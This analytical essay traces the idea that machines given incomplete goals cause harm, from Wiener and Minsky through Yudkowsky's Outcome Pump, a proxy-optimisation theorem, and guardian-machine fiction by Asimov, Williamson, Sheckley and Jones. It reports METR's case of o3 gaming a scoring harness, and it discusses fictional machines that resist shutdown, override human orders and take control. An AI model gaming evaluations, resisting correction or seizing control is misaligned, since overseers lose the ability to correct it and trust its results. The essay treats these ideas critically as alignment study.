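Wiener thought magic was dangerous because it is "singularly literal-minded". The apprentice never told the broom when to stop, and the father did not say that the money must not cost him his son. But the tale of the fisherman doesn't fit this moral, because the fisherman makes no wish for the jinni to misread. The jinni, who seems to have turned murderous through long imprisonment, is closer to Frankenstein's creature than to the broom.

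The paw is a doubtful case too. The holy man who enchanted it wanted to prove the folly of defying fate, so its owners' wishes are presumably supposed to end badly. Without that curse, the son's death would need some other explanation, because a paw that only had to deliver £200 could have done so through a legacy or a lucky bet as easily as through a fatal accident. The broom is a better match for the later argument, because the flood follows from simply carrying on with the task. But the broom repeats one action and is too stupid to look for a better way to get water into the house.

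On the four-level scale, the broom and the paw supply an image of the outcome and a mechanism, in which a powerful servant carries out an incomplete order. They give no reason to expect real machines to behave like this.

### Wiener's argument

Wiener had his central idea by 1949, when the *New York Times* invited him to write about the coming machine age. In his second draft, quoted in Freethink's *AI doomerism isn't new. Meet the original alarmist*, he wrote that machines would do "what we ask them to do and not what we ought to ask them". The newspaper never printed the essay. According to dusan's *Norbert Wiener* (2013), it lay in the MIT archives until an independent scholar found it in December 2012. Wiener's 1960 article was the first of the three texts discussed here to make the reasoning public.

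Wiener began with an objection he heard constantly, that nothing can come out of a machine that its maker has not put in, so the maker will always be able to control it. His counterexample was a checkers program that Arthur Samuel had written at IBM. The program scored every legal move by adding up features such as the number of pieces and their mobility, each multiplied by a weight, and chose the move with the highest score. It also kept a record of past games and used it to revise the weights, so that positions typical of won games scored higher. In a small example in Wiener's book, the weights for command of the board, mobility and number of pieces are 10, 3 and 2 instead of 9, 4 and 4.

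After ten to twenty hours of this, the program could beat Samuel. He was no expert, and after more instruction and practice he could beat it again, but Wiener thought it was enough that the program had learned to win at all. Samuel had chosen the program's goal and the factors it could consider, but he had not foreseen how it would play.

Wiener's next point was that machines may act faster than people can understand them. He granted that people can eventually understand any machine they make, but by then the machine may have long since finished its task, and criticism would come too late to prevent any damage. He compared this to a driver who sees the wall only when the car has already hit it.

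Wiener argued that an operator who can switch a machine off also needs to know when to do it. He compared the operator to a patient with locomotor ataxia, a disease of the nervous system. The patient's muscles and motor nerves may be sound, but he falls over because he gets no information about the position of his legs. The operator must also act in time. If the apprentice had had to look up the right spell in his master's library, he might have drowned before he found it.

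Wiener concluded from these steps that if people use a machine they cannot interfere with once it has started, they must make sure beforehand that its purpose is the one they really desire and not "a colorful imitation of it". This is a third-level statement, and his reasons apply to any fast machine that learns. It is also conditional, because if the machine is slow or its operator can follow what it is doing, somebody can correct a faulty purpose like any ordinary mistake.

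Wiener's main example was nuclear war. He thought it quite likely that learning machines would one day help decide when to launch the missiles. Such a machine could not learn from real nuclear wars, because humanity would probably be gone before there had been enough of them. It would have to learn from war games, which need rules for who has won. If those rules differ from what the country wants, Wiener warned, the machine may find a policy that wins "on points" but sacrifices everything else, including national survival. The book adds that the machine will consider survival only if the programmer includes it in the definition of victory.

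Wiener had two reasons to worry that somebody would fail to do that. Armies have always played war games whose rules lag behind the facts, and nobody had experience of a war in which both sides used atomic weapons, so they could only guess at the damage. He also thought that the people guessing had interests. Officers who expected little secondary damage could look patriotic, while admitting that nuclear war was pointless would leave generals without a purpose and missile companies without a market. Someone might therefore give a machine a bad goal because the omission was convenient, which does not happen in the tales.

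Wiener did not think engineers could solve the problem with failsafe devices, because such devices only guard against dangers that somebody has recognised. Engineers can design a pump to empty itself instead of exploding when it breaks down, but only if they know that pumps can explode. He also pointed out that people had always described their purposes badly, and that this had done little harm because their tools were weak.

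Wiener's remedy was to keep a person involved while the machine works. His example was translation. One program could translate an English text into Danish and another could translate it back, and if the result did not match the original, something had gone wrong. But a match would not prove the Danish was good, and Wiener doubted that linguists would soon be able to write down what makes a good translation. So he proposed that an expert translator correct the machine's work, as a schoolteacher corrects pupils. He wanted doctors to stay involved in diagnosis for similar reasons. The remedy fails in nuclear war, because there are no experts to correct the machine.

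Wiener's 1960 article also gives a second warning, which is easy to confuse with the first. He recalled that clever Greek slaves must often have controlled their Roman owners, and argued that complete intelligence and complete subservience do not go together. The slaves had wishes of their own, but the war-game machine can do damage without any, by following exactly the rules it learned from.

### The bottle factory

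Wiener's least dramatic example, a bottle factory, appears in the article but not in the book. The owner programs his factory for maximum productivity and goes bankrupt because it makes six months' worth of bottles that nobody will buy before he learns that he should have stopped production.

Wiener gave no figures, but invented ones make the mechanism clearer. Suppose the factory can make 10,000 bottles a day, customers buy 4,000, and each bottle costs £0.10 to make and sells for £0.15.

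| Goal | Made per day | Sold per day | Cost | Income | Daily result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum output | 10,000 | 4,000 | £1,000 | £600 | £400 loss |
| Output matched to demand | 4,000 | 4,000 | £400 | £600 | £200 profit |

After the factory has run at maximum output for 180 days without a malfunction, the owner has 1.08 million unsold bottles and has lost £72,000. He could have earned £36,000 in the same time.

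Output was a reasonable target for an owner who had only ever run a small factory. Up to 4,000 bottles a day, each additional bottle adds 5p of profit, so he would have found that more output always meant more money. Beyond 4,000, each additional bottle loses 10p, so a factory powerful enough to pass that point can increase output while reducing profit.

The numbers also show why Wiener cared so much about time. An owner who counts his stock every week will notice the problem after 42,000 surplus bottles, which cost him £4,200. If the factory is ten times as fast and demand is unchanged, the surplus after a week is 672,000 bottles, which cost him £67,200. A weekly count that was enough to protect him before might now come too late.

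### Minsky and wishes that people do not have

The factory owner knew he wanted money but wrote down something else. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, doubted that people usually know what they want. He made the point in *Afterword to Vernor Vinge's novel, True Names* (1984), which he later revised.

Minsky expected programming as people then knew it to disappear. People would convey what they wanted through gestures and examples instead of spelling out procedures, and "intention-understanding programs" would write the code. He welcomed this, but he thought it always dangerous to give up responsibility for understanding how our wishes will come true. He warned that the more methods we leave open to a servant, the more ways it has to misread the goal, and that we may not notice until it is too late. So far this is close to Wiener, and Minsky also cites the sorcerer's apprentice,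 the monkey's paw and Faust.

Minsky then argued that people writing a program or an essay are often tempted to deceive themselves by thinking that they know what they would like to happen and just can't express it clearly enough. He considered this a flattering picture, in which the mind contains a single self with definite wishes, and argued that people are not built that way. In the revised version he added that "Our goals themselves are ambiguous."

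If Minsky is right, Wiener's advice to put in the purpose we really desire can be impossible to follow. Suppose the factory owner wants profit, but also wants to keep his workers and to run the biggest bottle works in the county. He has never decided how much profit he would give up for either. A more careful instruction can't convey a decision he hasn't made, and a machine that must choose between these aims will have to make that decision for him.

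Minsky saw the greatest risk in programs that make themselves more and more powerful. People would want such programs for their power, but also to avoid having to work out what they themselves want. He suggested that most of us, if a genie offered us three wishes, would first ask it to tell us what we want most. With machines this powerful, "the slightest accident of careless design" could put their goals ahead of ours. His examples from fiction included the robots of "With Folded Hands", whose stated purpose is to protect people from themselves.

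Minsky thus combined the misstated wish with self-improvement, which Wiener had not done in his argument about purposes. But he did not explain why the *slightest* accident should be enough. Small design mistakes often have small effects, and a slightly wrong recipe still makes a cake. So something about powerful machines, or about goals, must magnify the error.

### The Outcome Pump

Yudkowsky offered an explanation in a 2007 blog post, *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*. It centres on an imaginary device called the Outcome Pump, which has no mind and contains a tiny time machine. The user specifies an outcome, and the time machine keeps resetting time until that outcome occurs by itself.

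The user can also make some outcomes merely more likely, by setting the probability of a reset. Suppose that a fair coin is about to land, and that the device resets time in 99 per cent of cases after heads and in 1 per cent after tails. Tails then becomes 99 times as likely as heads. In general, the chance of ending up with an outcome is proportional to

(its ordinary chance) × (1 − its reset probability)

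In Yudkowsky's story, the user is in a wheelchair outside a burning building and his mother is inside. The device cannot take instructions in English, so he shows it a photograph of her and sets the reset probability to fall as she gets further from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her body high into the air.

Some invented numbers show how this could happen without any malice. A firefighter has an ordinary chance of 1 in 100 of carrying her 30 metres away, and the gas main has a chance of 1 in 10,000 of exploding and throwing her 200 metres. The settings keep one in a million of the runs that leave her 30 metres away, and one in a thousand of those that leave her 200 metres away. Multiplying gives 1 in 100 million for the firefighter and 1 in 10 million for the explosion. The explosion is therefore ten times as likely as the rescue, although it was originally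 a hundred times less likely.

The story of the paw gave no reason why the harmful route should win. Here there is one, because the device is an optimiser and violent events can move a body further than firefighters do. The more strongly the settings reward distance, the more unusual the winning outcome can be.

Yudkowsky's device has a Regret Button as a safety feature, and its settings make any future in which the user presses the button extremely unlikely. The user is reaching for the button when a burning beam falls and crushes him. His death satisfies the condition as well as his contentment would, because a dead user cannot press the button. Wiener had worried that the operator of a fast machine would not know when to use the switch. Yudkowsky's user does know, but the device selects against futures in which he manages to use it.

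Adding rules one at a time has the same problem as adding penalties for the chess robot. If the user forbids explosions, his mother might instead fall from a second-floor window and break her neck. He also wants her not to be burned or terrified, and to stay in touch with her family. Yudkowsky concluded that there is "no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality."

This conclusion seems too strong for most real machines. A firefighter does not share all of the user's values but can be trusted to bring the user's mother out alive, because most of the awful alternatives are beyond his abilities or would never occur to him. Yudkowsky allows for something similar when he exempts genies that "aren't very powerful or intelligent". His claim is about a device that selects among all physically possible futures, and how far it applies to a given AI depends on the range of actions the AI can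 find and carry out.

Yudkowsky's point was about how much a machine would have to *want*, not how much it could understand. In a note added in 2024, he complained that people were misreading the post as a claim that a superintelligence could not understand or predict human values. A reader in 2026 may make the same mistake by objecting that current AI models understand a request to rescue someone's mother.

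In June 2025, METR reported that it had asked OpenAI's model o3 to write a faster version of a program. The model instead found the correct answer that the scoring software had already computed, returned it, and interfered with the software's measurement of time. This earned it a good score without a faster program. The harm was trivial, since it only spoiled a test. METR found that such models, when asked, recognised that this kind of behaviour was not what the user wanted, so a lack of understanding does not explain it.

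### What happens to whatever the goal omits

The Outcome Pump is a thought experiment, and a sceptic can object that Yudkowsky chose a burning building for effect. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) proved a theorem giving conditions under which pursuing an incomplete goal must cause harm.

Their model describes the world by L attributes that a person cares about. The person's utility U rises whenever any attribute rises. Resources are limited, so the attributes cannot all be high at once, and each has a minimum value. The person gives a robot a substitute measure for U, called a proxy, which also rises with its attributes but includes only J of them, where J is smaller than L. The robot then changes the world step by step to increase the proxy.

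Their example is a system that recommends content to users. The designer cares about advertising revenue (A), the quality of engagement (B), the diversity of the content (C) and the well-being of the community (D). Utility is the sum A + B + C + D, and limited attention imposes the constraint A² + B² + C² + D² ≤ 100. Well-being is very hard to measure, so the designer uses A + B as the proxy. Suppose that A and B start at 1, that C and D start at 7, and that nothing can fall below zero. As the system raises the proxy, the numbers change like this:

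| A and B, each | C and D, each | Proxy (A + B) | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 3 | 6.4 | 6 | 18.8 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 6 | 3.7 | 12 | 19.5 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first the designer benefits, as the factory owner did below 4,000 bottles. After the third row, each gain in revenue and engagement is worth less than the diversity and well-being lost. In the last row, the proxy is at its maximum and utility is lower than at the start.

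The omitted attributes end up at zero because, if any diversity were left, the system could give up a little of it, use the freed attention for revenue, and raise the proxy further. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove the general result that if the robot settles on a final state, every omitted attribute is at its lowest possible value in that state.

That need not be a catastrophe, and in the example utility only falls from 16 to 14.1. Their main theorem gives the conditions for unlimited harm. Choose any level of utility, however low. If the model's conditions hold and an omitted attribute can fall far enough, a robot that keeps optimising an incomplete proxy will bring utility down to that level or below. It does not matter which attributes the designer picks or which algorithm the robot uses. The result depends on several assumptions:

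- The robot goes on until the proxy is as high as it can get, or rises without limit. A system that stopped at the third row of the table would have done nothing but good.
- The attributes compete for something scarce. If the robot could raise revenue without using anything that diversity needs, it would have no reason to reduce diversity.
- At least one omitted attribute has a very low floor, so that things can get terrible before it reaches its minimum.
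- For any given level of utility, the possible states that reach it form a "compact" set. Loosely, this means that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad.

The last assumption fails if people are always willing to accept one unit less diversity for one unit more revenue, and the robot can always make that trade. Revenue could then replace diversity forever and nobody would be worse off. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell treat diminishing returns as the usual case, in which the first units of anything matter most. That seems right for things such as food, sleep and company, but the theorem doesn't establish whether it is true of everything a given AI might affect. The theorem also doesn't specify how long the good phase lasts, so an incomplete goal could serve its author well for years.

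One of the two remedies they examine is for the robot to leave the omitted attributes unchanged, so that every gain in a suitably chosen proxy is a real gain. But it is hard to see how a robot could avoid affecting a long list of things that nobody has written down.

The alternative is to let the person change the proxy at regular intervals. This guarantees nothing if the robot may waste resources, since it could destroy much of the diversity for a tiny gain in revenue before the first change. If the robot does not waste resources, the person can set the proxy to the attributes where a little more of the scarce resource would currently add the most utility. In the table, these are at first A and B, because they are low. At the third row, all four attributes are equally worth improving, and the person should stop the robot. Changing the proxy this way guarantees improvement as long as the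 robot changes the world slowly enough for the person to react and does not obstruct the changes to the proxy.

This is quite close to Wiener's remedy and depends on the same comparison of speeds. He wrote in 1964 that he would hate to ride in the first self-steering car unless it had a handle he could use to take over if it drove at a tree. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that, under their assumptions, someone who checks on the system often enough and can intervene can do well with an incomplete goal. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists their paper with others that discuss reducing risk by limiting a system's power to optimise. Such a limit would stop the process somewhere near the middle of the table.

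Even a designer who included every attribute could go wrong by valuing one of them slightly too highly. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) studies an agent that can get a large reward for reaching its real goal, but must then spend a very long time in an ordinary state. The proxy also gives a small reward for being in a state that is useful only as a step towards the goal. Suppose that the agent gets 100 for reaching the goal once in every thousand steps and nothing for the other steps, an average of 0.1 a step. If the intermediate state gives a reward of 5 a step, the agent scores fifty times as much by staying there and never reaching the goal.

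## Machines that protect people by ruling them

A designer who worries about what a goal leaves out might put people's safety above everything else. Isaac Asimov's robots work on this principle. From the 1940s to the 1960s, several writers, including Asimov, imagined where it could lead in stories about guardian machines, which take away people's freedom by carrying out an order to protect or serve them.

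### The Three Laws as a ranking

Asimov first spelled out his Three Laws of Robotics in the story "Runaround" (1942). The literary scholar Sims (2016), in *Of the People, for the People, by the Robots*, gives them in full. Slightly shortened, they are:

1. A robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, let one come to harm.
2. A robot must obey human orders, except where they conflict with the First Law.
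3. A robot must protect its own existence, except where this conflicts with the First or Second Law.

Without the words "through inaction", a robot could obey the law by standing switched off in a cupboard, because it would injure nobody. The words require the robot to help anyone in danger whenever it can, and since somebody is always in some danger, they turn a prohibition into a task that never ends.

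Asimov knew that the clause caused trouble. In "Little Lost Robot" (1947), scientists at a research station work briefly in radiation that does them no harm, but their robots keep rushing in to rescue them. The station therefore orders some robots without the clause. Asimov's robot psychologist, Susan Calvin, points out that such a robot could drop a heavy weight over a man's head, knowing it could catch the weight in time, and then let it fall.

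The exceptions in the Second and Third Laws put the three laws in a strict ranking, which works like alphabetical order. "Azure" comes before "baby" because of its first letter, whatever letters follow. Suppose a woman has a 0.1 per cent risk of serious harm over the next year if she comes and goes as she likes, and a 0.05 per cent risk if her robot keeps her indoors. If she orders it to unlock the door, the ranking requires it to refuse, because reducing her risk of harm comes before obeying her.

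| | Risk of harm (First Law) | Order obeyed (Second Law) | Her freedom (no law) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Door unlocked | 0.1% | Yes | Kept |
| Door locked | 0.05% | No | Lost |

A robot that tries to minimise the risk of harm will compare the figures in the first column and lock the door. It would consult the second column only if the first were a tie, and it has no reason to look at the third. If the harm is a death that would shorten her life by forty years, a year indoors gains her 0.0005 × 40 = 0.02 years of life on average, or about a week. Hardly anyone would stay indoors for a year to gain a week, but the robot would keep her there even if the gain were one second.

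The Second Law also almost never determines what a robot does, because two courses of action rarely carry exactly the same risk. A robot ordered to make tea, for example, would have to consider the risk that someone might be scalded.

An engineer might tell the robot to ignore small differences in risk, say those below 0.1 percentage points, but its preferences could then run in a circle, like those of Omohundro's traveller between Memphis, New York and Chicago. Suppose that staying in carries a risk of 0.02 per cent, a walk 0.09 and a drive to the sea 0.16, and that the woman would rather drive than walk and rather walk than stay in. The robot prefers the walk to staying in, and the drive to the walk, because each difference is only 0.07 points and so it obeys her. But it prefers staying in to the drive, because that difference is 0.14 points and the First Law overrides her wishes.

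Treating every risk below some fixed limit as zero would avoid the circle, but somebody has to choose the limit. For a machine that looks after a million people, the difference between a limit of 0.1 per cent and one of 0.05 per cent is 500 people harmed each year. It may well be right to accept that number for the sake of a million people's freedom, but the Three Laws don't help with that decision.

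In Asimov's stories, the Laws work more like forces of different strengths than a strict ranking, which makes his robots more flexible but harder to predict. In "Runaround", two engineers on Mercury send a robot to fetch selenium from a pool near something dangerous to robots. They give the order casually, and the manufacturer has strengthened this expensive model's drive to protect itself. The robot circles the pool at the distance where the two influences balance. Under a strict ranking, it would have gone straight in, because obedience outranks self-protection.

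### The perfect servants

Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" appeared in John W. Campbell's magazine Astounding Science Fiction in 1947, five years after "Runaround". Williamson wrote it after the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, worried that inventions made with the best intentions might prove disastrous in the long run.

The main character, Underhill, sells clumsy household androids in a small town. A competitor opens an agency there for sleek black humanoids, which all share a single brain on a distant planet. They follow a Prime Directive, "To Serve and Obey, And Guard Men from Harm", and offer every household a free trial. When Underhill absent-mindedly drives through cross traffic, a humanoid tells him that driving is much too dangerous for human beings and that every car will soon have a humanoid driver. The humanoids rebuild his house with doors he can't open himself, because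 people no longer need to open doors. *The Humanoids*, a Kirkus review of a volume containing the story and its sequel, describes a life in which anything dangerous, exciting or new is "utterly forbidden".

The directive puts serving and obeying before guarding, but in practice the humanoids give priority to guarding. When Underhill says he would rather run his own business and take care of himself, the humanoid replies that this is impossible under the Prime Directive. The humanoids ask him to sign over his property. When he refuses, the bank, now staffed by humanoids, has him declared bankrupt, and judges with humanoid assistants evict him within days.

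Troynovant's *Perfect Servants* compares the directive with Asimov's Laws and finds that it makes the same basic points but has no explicit rule about self-preservation. The humanoids tell Underhill that they cannot injure anyone "unless to prevent greater injury to another", an exception missing from Asimov's First Law. A robot that must neither injure people nor let them come to harm will sometimes need that exception.

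Underhill's lodger, an old man called Sledge, is the inventor of the humanoids. His discoveries in physics had led to weapons that ruined his planet, and he wanted to build machines that nobody could use for war. In the text reprinted in Sam Moskowitz's anthology *Doorway Into Time*, Sledge recalls that older machines had seemed to him dangerously open to "human tampering". He trusted the directive more than he trusted people, so he designed the central brain to protect itself against any interference. The humanoids resist correction, as Omohundro would expect of an optimiser, but they do so because Sledge built them that way, not because they worked out that they need to survive in order to serve.

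The humanoids can also efficiently remove unhappy memories and any purpose that threatens their work. Sledge and Underhill build a device to switch off the directive from a distance. According to Writing Atlas' plot summary, *With Folded Hands*, the device fails, and Sledge becomes so ill that he has to accept the humanoids' care. When Underhill visits him in hospital, the humanoids say that a brain tumour had made Sledge imagine that he was their creator and wanted to rebel. Underhill gives in and accepts their service.

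Bostrom later named this kind of outcome "perverse instantiation" in *Superintelligence*. A machine does this when it meets the criteria of its goal in a way that violates the intentions of the people who set it. In one of his examples, a machine with the goal of making people happy implants electrodes in the pleasure centres of their brains. Williamson's humanoids do something very close to this when they cure Sledge of his objections. Sledge wanted people to be safe and content, and he fits that description once he no longer remembers why he was unhappy.

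The fault is mainly in the rule, which mentions harm and service but not freedom. The humanoids hardly need to misread it to forbid driving, which really is dangerous. But the rule does so much damage only because Sledge gave them the power to enforce it everywhere and made sure nobody could change it. The machine in Campbell's "The Machine" concludes that its care is bad for people and leaves, but the humanoids cannot reach that conclusion.

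The story itself contains a possible remedy. An amendment to the Prime Directive stops the humanoids from helping or hindering Sledge, and only Sledge, unless he asks. He might have spared everyone else much harm by giving them the same right. But the amendment fails him in the end, when he urgently needs medical care and can get it only by asking the humanoids for help. The free trials also suggest that most households would have asked for the humanoids anyway. Underhill's wife is delighted to have her hair done and her dinner cooked, and she cries at the thought of sending the humanoid away. A right to refuse offers limited protection if it gets harder to use as other people give theirs up.

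In his 2009 essay *Value is Fragile*, Yudkowsky argued that human values have many parts and that losing just one could ruin the future. For example, a machine that shared all our values except our dislike of repetition might find the single best experience and replay it for ever. In "With Folded Hands", the missing value is the wish to do things for oneself. People have food, health, safety and fine houses, but Underhill still finds his life a prison.

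But the story can't support Yudkowsky's stronger claim that a future without a detailed inheritance of human values would contain almost nothing of worth. Underhill's children still have their lives ahead of them, and their mother enjoys hers, at least at first. Williamson makes it plausible only that one omission can spoil a good deal for people who care about what is missing.

Williamson's story goes further than *R.U.R.* on the four-level scale. Once the humanoids have their order, their abilities and their protection against change, the rest of the plot follows from ordinary facts, such as that people crash cars. It doesn't depend on a scientist giving the machines feelings or on mistreatment making them angry. The story is an informal argument as well as a mechanism, because a reader could apply the same reasoning to other machines with a similar order. Williamson doesn't, however, consider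 how likely anyone is to build such machines.

### What counts as murder

In Robert Sheckley's *Watchbird* (1953), flying machines have a much narrower order, to prevent murder. They patrol American cities, detect the brain waves and gland secretions of people about to kill, and stun them with an electric shock. Some killers do not give off these signs, so watchbirds that could not learn would stop only about 70 per cent of murders. The engineers therefore add learning circuits so that the machines can look for new signs of murder and share what they find.

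At first the watchbirds cut violent crime by half, and then by half again. Then one knocks out a man in a slaughterhouse, and another prevents an execution. Others attack a farmer who is whipping his horse, a fisherman whose family is starving, and a surgeon, whose patient dies while the watchbird stands guard. An old man tries to swat a fly and dies from the shock a watchbird gives him. Eventually the watchbirds protect cars from drivers who try to switch off the engine, and the Earth from farmers who want to plough.

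The watchbirds' definition of murder was poor even before they began to learn. It covered any act of violence by one living organism that stops "the functions of a living organism". Fish, cattle and grass are living organisms, so the watchbird that stopped the fisherman was applying the rule more consistently than its makers had expected. The chief engineer, Macintyre, more or less admits this when he says that everybody had assumed the watchbirds "would think as we do", and that the makers ought to have qualified the conditions. Gelsen, who owns the factory, doubts that they could have, because they would first have had to know exactly what murder is and why, and people don't know that.

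With cars, radios and the Earth, the watchbirds' mistake is one of interpretation. They reason that if they are alive, other machines that run must be alive too. This extends the word "alive" far beyond its ordinary use, and a dictionary would not have helped, because the watchbirds have none of the interests that make people draw the line where they do. The philosophers Cappelen and Dever (2024) argue in *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics* that real AI systems might also use human words to express something other than what humans mean by them. If a system prints that a borrower is high-risk, the output may not mean what a bank clerk would mean by the same sentence. They also think that people could find ways to communicate with such a system. The watchbirds' makers never set up a way to check what the machines have come to mean by "murder".

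The machines' idea of themselves matters most when the engineers try to shut them down. The watchbirds come in for repairs once a week, and one company switches off about a quarter of its machines when they do. The others learn of this, classify it as the killing of living organisms, and stop coming back. Gelsen had thought this impossible because the watchbirds had no sense of self-preservation. He was right that they had none, but they protect themselves for the same reason they protect flies, which is that they class both as living organisms. Omohundro's chess robot, by contrast, would resist being unplugged whether or not it thought it was alive.

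Sheckley also describes a feedback in which the watchbirds' broader definition of murder makes them think they are failing, which leads them to use more force. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a city had 1,000 violent attacks on people each year, and that the watchbirds reduce these to 250 but begin to count a million attacks on insects, fish and plants. Their total rises from 1,000 to 1,000,250, although attacks on people have fallen by three-quarters. In the story, the watchbirds notice that murder has increased enormously since they began work and conclude that mild shocks are not enough, so they start to kill. Soon people are less safe too. A police captain says that there is more murder than ever, and one of his officers blames the watchbirds for being too busy guarding cars and attacking spiders.

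The watchbirds have no equivalent of the "through inaction" clause in Asimov's First Law. Famine spreads because nobody can harvest grain or slaughter cattle, but they don't intervene, since letting someone starve is an omission, not an act. If they had the clause, they would have to feed everyone, but they would also have a reason to supervise everyone, as the humanoids do. So a designer can't avoid both outcomes just by choosing whether to include the clause.

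Macintyre assures Gelsen early on that the machines won't decide to rule the world, because they have no more consciousness or will than a thermometer. Nothing in the story contradicts him. Sheckley thus deliberately made the machines dangerous without having them revolt, a few years before Wiener published his warning about the purposes we give machines.

Gelsen proposes letting the watchbirds wear out, which would take six months to a year. The government instead builds Hawks, faster machines that hunt watchbirds, and leaves out restricting circuits because there is no time. The Hawks also have learning circuits, and in the last lines one of them discovers that metal birds are not the only living organisms it could kill. The government's choice is understandable, since people are starving and Gelsen's plan would let the famine continue for months, but the Hawks are again unsupervised machines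 with a badly defined order, and they are more powerful than the watchbirds.

### An order to defend a country

In D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus* (1966), a supercomputer is ordered to defend the United States. *Dark Side of All-Powerful AI Predicted in 1966 Science Fiction Novel* (Savino, 2023), a short opinion piece, outlines the plot. Charles Forbin builds the machine, which nobody can stop or break into. Soon after he switches it on, it prints an unprompted message that there is "another mechanism", a similar Soviet machine called Guardian. Colossus finds a way to contact Guardian, and when the humans cut the connection, Colossus threatens to launch a missile unless they restore it within minutes. The two machines merge, then order killings and threaten destruction whenever people refuse their demands.

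The order to defend its country already gives Colossus reasons for what it does. Guardian is the greatest threat to that country, and Colossus is the greatest threat to the country Guardian defends. As long as each machine serves its own government, either might have to fire. Once they act as one, neither government can start a nuclear war, and each machine has done its job better than its builders thought possible. The main remaining danger is then the people who might undo this. Savino instead attributes the machine's behaviour to its slowly becoming self-aware, although he adds that its ultimate goal is not evil. If self-awareness were the cause, *Colossus* would be another story of revolt.

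In a broadcast at the end of the 1970 film *Colossus: The Forbin Project*, the machine says roughly that people built it to prevent war and that it has done so. It says it will restrain humanity because humanity is its own worst enemy. It admits to killing thousands to save millions later, and promises to end famine and disease. It adds that people will lose only their pride, because freedom is an illusion.

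In this story, more than in the others, the fault lies in the power that people gave the machine. A machine that could only advise a president could not enforce its demand for a connection. The order is also defective, because "defend the country" does not include leaving it free to govern itself. But people give generals similar orders without disaster, since others can dismiss a general. Forbin's employers wanted a defence that no enemy could switch off, and they got one that they couldn't switch off either. Colossus keeps the nation alive but takes away its independence, whereas Wiener's war-game machine, from the same decade, would sacrifice the nation's survival to win on points.

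### Machines that rule well

Asimov wrote a story in which machines take control of the world for its own good, and he seems to have approved. In "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), four regional Machines plan the world economy. They have ended war and poverty but have begun to make small mistakes. One region produces too much steel, and a canal falls behind schedule. Stephen Byerley, the World Coordinator, suspects sabotage by the Society for Humanity, which opposes the Machines, and asks Susan Calvin for her opinion.

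Calvin concludes that the Machines are making these mistakes on purpose. They have generalised the First Law from human beings to humanity, and since humanity would suffer without them, they must protect themselves. They do this as gently as they can, through mistakes that remove a few opponents from positions of influence and do hardly any other damage. Byerley finds the prospect horrible, but Calvin thinks it wonderful, because from now on "all conflicts are finally evitable".

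Sims sets out the case for the Machines fairly. Asimov was writing soon after a world war and two atomic bombs, when a world without war might have seemed worth almost any sacrifice. His robots are honest, incorruptible and "essentially decent", and their decency doesn't depend on mood or ambition. Calvin makes a further argument, which the last pages of I, Robot do not refute. She says people were never really in charge of their future, because they were always at the mercy of economic forces, climate and war that they did not understand. In her view, the Machines have taken control from these blind forces and use it kindly.

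An obvious objection is that nobody agreed to be ruled by the Machines. The Second Law requires robots to obey people, but the First Law allows the Machines to overrule anyone, and Sims argues that this removes representation and accountability. He contrasts Asimov with Philip K. Dick, whose novel *Vulcan's Hammer* (1960) also has a computer that ends war and poverty. Dick's hero helps to destroy it because nobody can challenge a ruler when only that ruler has all the information. Sims sees this as a question of control rather than competence. He thinks most Americans would side with Dick and regard paternalism by robots as "itself a form of harm", though he says he is undecided.

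If paternalism is a harm, the Machines are breaking their own First Law. One could try to repair the Law by telling them to count the loss of freedom as an injury. The robot might then let the woman out from behind the locked door, because keeping her there would definitely harm her while only slightly lowering her risk of another harm. But it would have to know how much freedom is worth how much safety, and the ranking of the Laws can't settle that, because both harms now fall under the First. The Law would need to define what counts as harm and how to weigh one harm against another, which would take a long and disputed theory of what is good for people.

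Asimov's Machines do count one kind of mental harm. According to Calvin, they will not reveal where they are taking humanity because knowing might make people unhappy and hurt their pride. They respond to this harm by hiding their rule. That strengthens the objection about consent, since people can't agree to an arrangement they don't know about or withdraw from it later.

Calvin's comparison with climate and war doesn't answer this objection either. People never had the power to question or replace the weather, but they could have kept that power over machines they built themselves. The stronger defence of the Machines is that they get things right, and that consent matters less when the alternative is another world war. Asimov wrote the Machines to be right, but outside the story people would have to establish that a machine's idea of humanity's good was correct, rather than just be confident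 of it as Sledge was, before they gave up the ability to correct it.

Asimov turned the Machines' generalisation into an explicit rule in his later fiction. Under the Zeroth Law, named in the novel *Robots and Empire* (1985), a robot may not harm humanity or, through inaction, allow humanity to come to harm. This law ranks above the other three, so a robot may injure one person to protect humanity, which the First Law as worded forbids.

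A strict ranking with humanity at the top is even more drastic than the original. If sacrificing a town would lower the risk of human extinction by one part in a billion, the robot must do it, however uncertain its estimate. No one can observe whether humanity is better off as directly as a robot can see that someone has broken a leg. Asimov seems to have been aware of this difficulty. In the novel, the robot Giskard allows a plot to go ahead that will slowly make the Earth radioactive, because he believes that humanity will benefit from leaving for other planets. His uncertainty about whether he is right destroys his brain. The fault lies in the rule, which requires a judgement that even a well-meaning and very capable robot can't make with confidence.

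### A safety proposal or a source of plots?

Many people have taken the Three Laws as a serious proposal for making robots safe, and Asimov gave them some encouragement. He was tired of stories in which robots turn on their makers, and he called the fear of this the "Frankenstein complex". He thought engineers would give robots safeguards as they do other tools, and he compared the Laws to what people want from any tool, that it should be safe, do its job and not break. Other writers adopted the Laws, and the robot Robby in the film *Forbidden Planet* (1956) cannot harm a human even on command.

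There is also good evidence that Asimov used the Laws to produce plots. He wrote in *The Rest of the Robots* (1964) that they had just enough ambiguity to supply the conflicts he needed for new stories. In "Runaround" the Laws leave a robot walking in circles, and in "Little Lost Robot" a small change to the First Law makes a robot dangerous. Sims likewise finds that *I, Robot*, the 1950 collection that ends with "The Evitable Conflict", shows how the Laws can conflict and produce results that people don't want.

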